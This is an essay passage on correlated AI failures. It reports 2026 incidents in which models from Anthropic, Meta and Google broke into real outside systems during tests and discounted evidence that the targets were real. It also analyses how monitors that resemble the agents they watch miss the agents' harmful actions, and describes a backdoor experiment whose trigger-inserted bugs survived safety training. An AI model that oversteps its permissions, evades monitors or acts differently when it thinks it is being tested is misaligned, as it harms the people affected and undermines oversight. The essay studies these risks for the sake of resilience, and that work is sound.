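In October 2026 a real shared dependency, the programming language PHP, came close to meeting most of the conditions. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would act before website owners could install the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

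Coverage was wide, though the 70% is the share of sites that use PHP, and attackers might not have been able to break into all of them. One working attack could have been the trigger, since criminals can automatically send the same attack to many sites. Owners could have rebuilt damaged websites but could not have undone the theft of data. As a crude fallback, they could restrict access until they had installed the fix. The checkers also worked, because AI-assisted audits found flaws that earlier reviewers had missed.

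By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). It is hard to know how much fast repairs, the access restrictions and luck each contributed to this. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since only five days had passed and a careful thief might leave no obvious sign.

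The PHP flaws therefore show that a very widely shared fault can be contained if people find it first and can fix it quickly. They don't show that AI models share blind spots, because the shared component was an ordinary programming language. If anything, AI helped here, though it would have been less useful for finding a comparable flaw that the leading models all tended to overlook.

### A monitor that resembles the system it watches

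The same problem can weaken AI oversight. A company might use a second AI system to read an agent's planned actions and block harmful ones. If this monitor catches 90% of harmful actions in a test, the company may expect it to catch 90% of the agent's harmful actions. But those actions aren't a random sample, because the agent has already avoided the ones it recognised as harmful.

Suppose a company's agent faces 100 situations in which the obvious course of action would do harm. It recognises the harm in 90 of them and chooses something else, but misses it in the other 10 and goes ahead. The company then adds a monitor that also recognises harm in 90 of the 100 situations. If they are the same 90, the monitor will catch none of the agent's 10 harmful actions, even though it is 90% accurate.

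Most monitors would fall between that extreme and full independence. If both systems have an error rate of p and their errors have correlation r, the monitor misses a share p + r(1 − p) of the agent's mistakes. With an error rate of 10%, this gives:

| Error correlation | Share of the agent's mistakes that the monitor catches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 54% |
| 1 | 0% |

The middle row is realistic in that tests in 2026 found error correlations of around 0.4 between leading models from different companies. But those tests involved exam questions and judgements of other models' answers, so applying the figure to monitors is conjecture. Models acting as judges do tend to favour answers from similar models, which suggests the concern is reasonable.

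A monitor might do better than the table implies, even if it uses the same model as the agent. The agent has to complete a task, while the monitor only has to decide whether one action is safe, which is often easier. The monitor can also receive different information, such as a list of forbidden actions. But the tests may overstate how well both systems perform. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If an agent behaves differently once it is deployed, a monitor's test score may be a poor predictor of how well it judges the agent's actions in real use.

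Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Ghanem argues that people who see the machine's verdict before forming their own view lose much of their independence from it. In a study Ghanem cites, people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to think their code was secure.

Oversight is most likely to work if some limits don't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular action. An agent with no permission to delete a database can't delete it, even if it tries to and both the monitor and a tired reviewer approve. But someone has to set those permissions correctly, and apparently that didn't happen in several tests in 2026.

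### Many copies with one disposition

So far the failures have been mistakes or bad information. A worse case would be a model with a harmful disposition, such as a tendency to deceive people when this helps it complete a task. All copies of the model have the same weights, so they would all have this tendency.

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, and one person in a thousand would steal from it if given the chance. The company should expect about ten thieves, and the other employees can help catch them. Now suppose it replaces everyone with copies of one model, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of having learned to steal. The expected number of thieves is still ten, but there is a 999-in-1,000 chance of having none and a 1-in-1,000 chance of having 10,000, with no honest colleague to report them. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, because the same opportunity could prompt each of them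 to steal.

According to Ghanem, researchers have produced something like this in the laboratory by training a model to insert exploitable bugs into code whenever a certain trigger appeared. The behaviour survived later safety training, which shows that a hidden disposition can persist. Because the researchers put it there on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how likely one is to arise by accident.

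A series of incidents in 2026 came closer to ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

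Testers commonly ask models to attack computers in cybersecurity tests, so the attacks by three companies' models are not in themselves a sign of a harmful goal or a shared disposition to break into other people's computers. At Anthropic, the set-up clearly contributed. The models had false information about where they were, and a correctly isolated test would have kept them away from real systems whatever they tried to do.

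The set-up was only part of the cause, though. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything in the four cases. This suggests that the models share a tendency to keep going despite evidence that they should stop. That is less sinister than a wish to do harm, but it could still be dangerous in many copies at once. If a hospital's agents all wrongly concluded that they were in a test, they might all treat real patients' records as practice material.

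Researchers would need to vary the two causes one at a time to separate them, as Whitney and Becker did with the mix of wire stories. They could put models from several companies in the same sealed environment, plant clues that the target was real, and count how often each model stopped. They could also give human security testers the same instructions and clues. If people carried on as often as the models did, the instructions would be the main cause. If only the models carried on, and all at similar rates, a shared disposition would be more likely. It would also help to know how many similar tests ended without incident, because the rate of break-ins depends on the total number of tests.

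The main reason a shared failure might be contained is that discovering it in one copy can reveal it in every copy. Suppose a disposition appears in one session out of 10,000. A thousand test sessions would have less than a 10% chance of revealing it, but if people then used the model in a million sessions a day, it would appear about 100 times on the first day. The provider could withdraw the model from everyone who used it through the provider's servers, much as OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. Copies also have different tasks and permissions, so most would have little opportunity to do serious harm.

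This works only if the disposition causes small problems before a large one. A disposition that stayed hidden until a rare trigger reached every copy would give no early warning. A provider also couldn't withdraw weights that people had already downloaded. There seems to be no known case of such a hidden disposition arising by accident in a widely used model.

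## What makes shared failures rarer or smaller, and at what cost?

The best protection against a shared failure is usually a check or fallback that doesn't depend on anything the systems share. Adding more models removes many of the errors that models make separately, but not the ones they all make together. Most remedies also make a system more expensive, slower or less accurate, so it isn't always worth replacing one good shared system with several different ones.

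### Putting it to a vote

Suppose five models answer every question, each is wrong on 10% of cases, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them happen to err on the same case. The probability of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or about 0.9%, less than a tenth of one model's error rate.

Now suppose all five models give the same wrong answer on 5% of cases and err independently on the rest. To keep its overall error rate at 10%, each model must be wrong on about 5.3% of the remaining cases. A majority vote is wrong on only 0.13% of those cases but on all of the shared 5%, so its total error rate is about 5.1%.

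| Models voting | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if 5% of cases defeat every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

The vote still halves the error rate, at roughly five times the price of asking one model, but adding more models can't remove the 5% that they all get wrong. The example implies an error correlation of about 0.47 between any two models, which is within the range researchers measured for leading models in 2026.

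The limit doesn't depend on having a fixed set of cases that defeat everyone. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a smoother model, in which each system has a hidden score on each question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. If the hidden scores have correlation ρ and each system's error rate is e, then as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches

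Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With e = 10% and ρ = 0.5, that is 3.5%, however many systems vote.

Chen points out that any method that outputs one of the models' own answers, such as a vote or a router (a program that chooses which model should answer), can't be right when every model is wrong. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, so no such method could have scored above 94.8%.

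People often fall short of that ceiling because they don't know which model to believe. Chen gave 15 models a hard set of questions. The best model answered 85% correctly, and at least one model was right on 97%. On an easier mixed set, the figures were 92.3% and 96.7%. Chen tried four routers on the easier set, and none reliably beat the best single model. One router, itself a language model, sent every question to the best model.

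A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Diversity Matters* (2026) explains that a vote counts all models equally, so several weaker ones that make the same mistake can outvote a stronger one. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because a user would have to know the test results to pick it. Still, anyone who already has a good idea which model is best has reason to be wary of combining its answers with those of weaker models.

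Voting works especially poorly among copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies forecasting together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. They were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that asking each copy to reason differently, for example by working backwards, did not help on competition mathematics.

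### Choosing models that differ

A buyer can do somewhat better by choosing models according to how much their answers differ instead of by brand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measures how much space is saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. A large saving means the answers share many patterns. The study compared all 501,942 groups of five from its 38 models. Under majority vote, the groups with the most varied patterns gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

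That is a modest gain. A group answered only if at least three models agreed, and the varied groups gave only slightly more correct answers, so part of the gain must have come from leaving more questions unanswered. This is useful if a doctor can take over those questions, but less so if nobody is available. The method is easy to apply, though, because it needs only the models' ordinary answers and no answer key.

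### Training models to err differently

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. They proved that the answer depends on why a model fails.

Missing data is one cause of shared failures. Suppose one loan applicant in 100 belongs to a group whose members repay reliably but look unusual on paper. If a lender trains all its models on the same 100 randomly chosen records, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none comes from this group. The models then all lack the same information and may all reject the same good borrowers. The lender would need about 460 records to reduce that chance below 1%, and about 920 for below 0.01%.

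Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can always avoid needing extra data. In the worst case, the developer must multiply the usual amount of data by a factor proportional to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail a given person. Training more models on the same records doesn't remove this requirement.

The other cause is chance within the training process, such as the random numbers that set a model's starting weights. If most random starts would have produced the right answer for a person, training again from a new start gives that person another chance. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods that are "pointwise replicable", which means that with the same random numbers but a different sample of data, the method gives the same answer about any one person with probability at least 1 − ρ. If such a method fails a person with probability q, below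 one half, and the developer runs it k times on one dataset, then

chance that all k models fail the person ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q = 5% and ρ = 1%, three models would all fail the person at most 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. This guarantee holds for at least 1 − √ρ = 90% of the datasets the developer might have drawn.

A method's consistency can produce variety. If changing the data rarely changes the answer, most of the remaining errors must come from the random numbers, and the developer can easily draw new ones.

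Replicability requires a lot of data, and the amount grows at least roughly as fast as 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues say that a developer who doesn't need replicability for other reasons would usually do better to train each model on a separate part of the data. Splitting a fixed dataset makes each model weaker, but in an idealised setting, two models trained on separate halves can have a lower joint failure rate than one model trained on all the data and used twice.

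These proofs cover yes-or-no decisions about cases from the same population as the training data, and the result about splitting also assumes that some available rule would classify everyone correctly. They don't cover written answers, and Cohen and colleagues leave models that share a pretrained component to future work. The proofs therefore don't show how often the three hospital assistants will fail together. But the argument about missing data probably still applies, because if no text about a rare drug interaction reached the foundation model, fine-tuning three copies on other subjects won't add the missing information.

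### Randomising some decisions

Randomness can also break up shared rejections without a second model. Suppose employers share a score and reject everyone below a cut-off. If each employer instead independently gives applicants just below the cut-off a 30% chance of an interview, one who applies to five employers is rejected by all of them 17% of the time (0.7⁵) instead of always. Each applicant chosen this way may take an interview from someone with a slightly higher score, which matters little if such small differences in score are unreliable. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people still go without work, though the lottery changes who they are.

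A stronger reason to randomise is that a shared system can stop learning. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone may abandon it, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. They prove that over a long enough period, people who share one record are more likely to end up misjudging the options than people split into groups with separate records.

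Even a little experimentation can prevent this, and Hedden and Raghavan note that Google and Netflix already experiment with what they show people. But experimenting gives some users a result that looks worse today. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates a way to limit this drawback, in which an AI adviser picks at random among several high-performing options instead of always recommending the best one.

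Companies may sometimes add variety for their own benefit. Kim and colleagues describe a model by Raghavan in which a company can do better by making its AI's output more random, or by using a different model from its competitors, than by using the most accurate one. This makes sense for advertising slogans, which lose value if a rival has the same one, but not for drug doses, where a hospital gains nothing by differing from the correct answer.

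### Checks that use something else

Chen's ceiling applies only to methods that choose among the models' own answers. A hospital can exceed it by checking those answers against a published dosing table. If this check caught 60% of the errors that remain after the five-model vote, the error rate would fall from 5.1% to about 2.1%. Adding six more models instead would reduce it only to 5.0%.

The Associated Press's separate vote count offered a partly independent check in 2000, but the networks didn't use it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that more reliable answers must come from better models or from tying answers to source documents (grounding), not from consensus.

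Someone has to keep the dose table up to date, and it will raise false alarms about patients who need unusual doses. It also detects only the errors its writers thought of. A hospital could easily lose the benefit by asking the same model to write the table.

### Slower updates

A customer who stays on a fixed version of a model can test the next one before switching, and a provider can release an update in stages. Suppose an update causes one harmful answer in 1,000, the provider serves a million answers a day, and it takes three days to find the fault and withdraw the update. The update produces 3,000 harmful answers if everyone gets it at once, but 30 if the provider limits it to 1% of traffic for those three days.

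But 30 harmful answers are harder to notice than 3,000, so the provider may take longer to find the fault. A staged release also fails if nobody measures the right thing. For example, OpenAI first tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small number of users, and they liked it.

Releasing updates slowly also delays repairs. When attackers already know about a flaw, as many people feared with PHP in October 2026, the last customers to get the fix are exposed the longest. Providers therefore need a faster route for urgent security fixes, even though a mistake in one would reach everyone quickly.

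### A fallback that people have practised

*Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025) argues for standards on backup and recovery for AI and for an off switch under human control. It points out that telephone service became much more reliable after several networks replaced a monopoly.

An off switch is useful only if people can manage without the system. If 1,000 hospitals have no other way to check doses, turning off a faulty model stops dose checks at all of them, and officials may hesitate to use the switch when they should. A second provider can help, but if all 1,000 hospitals have chosen the same one, it may not have enough computers for their combined traffic. Hospitals can find out by rehearsing the changeover together, because a hospital testing its backup alone would not reveal the shortage.

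Trained staff are often the most independent fallback, but may also be the most expensive. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace workers in critical infrastructure, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They also note that AI depends on the same electricity and communications networks that increasingly depend on AI. A power cut could therefore stop the AI that a grid operator needs to restore power. Practising manual operation would preserve the skills staff need, but the company would have to pay for time that produces nothing on an ordinary day.

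### Finding out what is shared

A hospital can't choose an independent backup unless it knows which model each product uses. Vendors could disclose this and lose little beyond some commercial secrecy. Attackers could also use the information to find products that share a newly discovered weakness, so vendors might give it only to customers and regulators. Disclosure alone may not make people more cautious, since *The Illusion of Consensus* found that people trust a consensus from one source as much as one from several.

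Disclosure shows which products share a model, but not how often they fail together. A regulator could measure that by sending the same test questions to a sample of applications across a sector and counting how often all of them are wrong. Correlations between pairs would not be enough. Suppose three systems are each wrong half the time. If either exactly one or all three are wrong on each question, with the four possible patterns equally likely, every pair has a correlation of zero, but all three fail together on a quarter of questions. If instead either none or exactly two are wrong, again with equally likely patterns, the pairs still have a correlation of zero, but all three never fail together. Chen proves that this problem is general for three or more models.

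Measuring rare joint failures takes many questions. If a regulator asks 300 questions and the systems never all fail on the same one, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the regulator would need about 3,000 questions without a joint failure. The computing is cheap, since all of Chen's reported experiments cost about $270. It would be harder to get access to private applications and to write thousands of realistic questions with reliable answers. The regulator would also have to repeat the test as models change.

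### One system made of many

Hedden and Raghavan offer a different remedy, which is to keep a single central system but have it combine every firm's algorithm. In principle, this system can do at least as well as the firms do separately, because it could reproduce their decisions. It can often do better by pooling their information.

In simulations with 1,000 job candidates, some firms shared one algorithm, some each used their own, and some shared the average of all the algorithms. The candidates' true values had a standard deviation of 1, and each algorithm's estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms that shared the average made the best hires. Firms with their own algorithms came close behind, and firms that shared one algorithm were further back.

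Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out. Averaging ten algorithms reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. But the simulation assumed independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves call implausible. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would fall only to about 0.37, and most of the benefit would be lost. They also doubt that combining algorithms is always practical, since someone would have to pay for each one and the data it needs.

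Their argument about accuracy is convincing, but there are other reasons to want separate systems. Suppose ten hospitals replace their ten assistants with one service that combines all ten models.

Combining the models may protect the hospitals from attacks at first, because an input has to fool enough of the models to change the result. But the models may share weak points, so *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes judging models by how much the attacks that break them differ. An attacker could also break into the software that combines the models. Either way, an attack that worked on one hospital would work on all ten.

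A change in one of the ten models moves the average by only about a tenth as much, so the service is steadier than any one model. But if the operator changes how it combines the models, perhaps by giving a cheap one more weight, the service's behaviour changes for all ten hospitals at once.

The combined service could also keep running after losing one model, but not if its operator shut it down. If the combined service and each separate assistant are all unavailable 1% of the time, the average hospital loses 1% of its service either way. But when the combined service fails, all ten hospitals lose it together, so doctors at one can't send their questions to another.

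The hospitals could reduce the last problem if each ran the same combination on its own computers. They would keep the accuracy and still make the same mistakes, but no single operator could switch off all ten. This would cost more and work only with models whose weights they could download.

### When sharing is the safer choice

A shared system also has advantages that are hard to match with several separate ones. A provider can repair it once for all its direct customers. One careful audit can cover many companies' decisions, as the study of pymetrics's records did. A large provider can afford more security specialists than a small vendor.

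The clearest drawback of diversity is that it may mean using worse models. Suppose 1,000 hospitals ask the same question. They can all use one model that is wrong 2% of the time, or each use a different model that is independently wrong 3% of the time. The shared model produces an average of 20 wrong answers per question, and the separate models produce 30. But the separate models almost never produce more than 50 wrong answers to a question, whereas the shared model produces 1,000 whenever it is wrong.

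Using separate, less accurate models could be worthwhile for hospitals if 1,000 simultaneous mistakes would exhaust the supply of an antidote, but not if the mistakes are in spelling. Real models are not independent, so the hospitals would accept the full loss of accuracy and get only part of the protection. A good shared model with an independent check will often be the better choice.

### What the rules ask for

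Some rules already require parts of this, mainly in finance. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and assess the risk of depending too heavily on one. They must also plan how to leave suppliers that support critical functions, and test their continuity plans at least once a year. These duties would probably cover a model that a bank calls over the internet. But a register of suppliers doesn't necessarily show which model is inside a supplier's product, so two banks with different suppliers could rely on the same model without knowing it.

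Article 15 of the EU's AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make high-risk AI systems robust, but doesn't say that a backup should use a different model. In the United States, Pendleton and colleagues write that few guardrails have emerged to manage AI's most acute risks. They want governments and companies to act before AI becomes so embedded in critical infrastructure that changing course costs too much. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with.

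### Planning for failures that get through

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that society should prepare to withstand AI failures as well as try to prevent them. Their position lies between that of people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and that of people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so model safety can be only one defence among many. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central.

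That essay announces a research organisation and mostly states a position. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a fuller case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They define resilience as taking action before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. They think these measures would help however AI develops.

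They also argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make shared failures worse, because attackers could exploit one weakness in every application built on the same model. Their precedent is the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows computers in the 2000s. They therefore favour more competition, including from open models, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

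Incident reports and early warnings are well justified, because a shared fault often looks like an isolated mistake to each person who sees it. Open models are a less certain remedy, because nobody can recall faulty copies and openness doesn't guarantee variety, as Qwen's dominance on Hugging Face shows.

Resilience also works better against some harms than others. A hospital can restore lost records from a backup but can't undo a fatal dose, so it still needs checks to prevent one. Governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, although many measures wouldn't require extraordinary powers.
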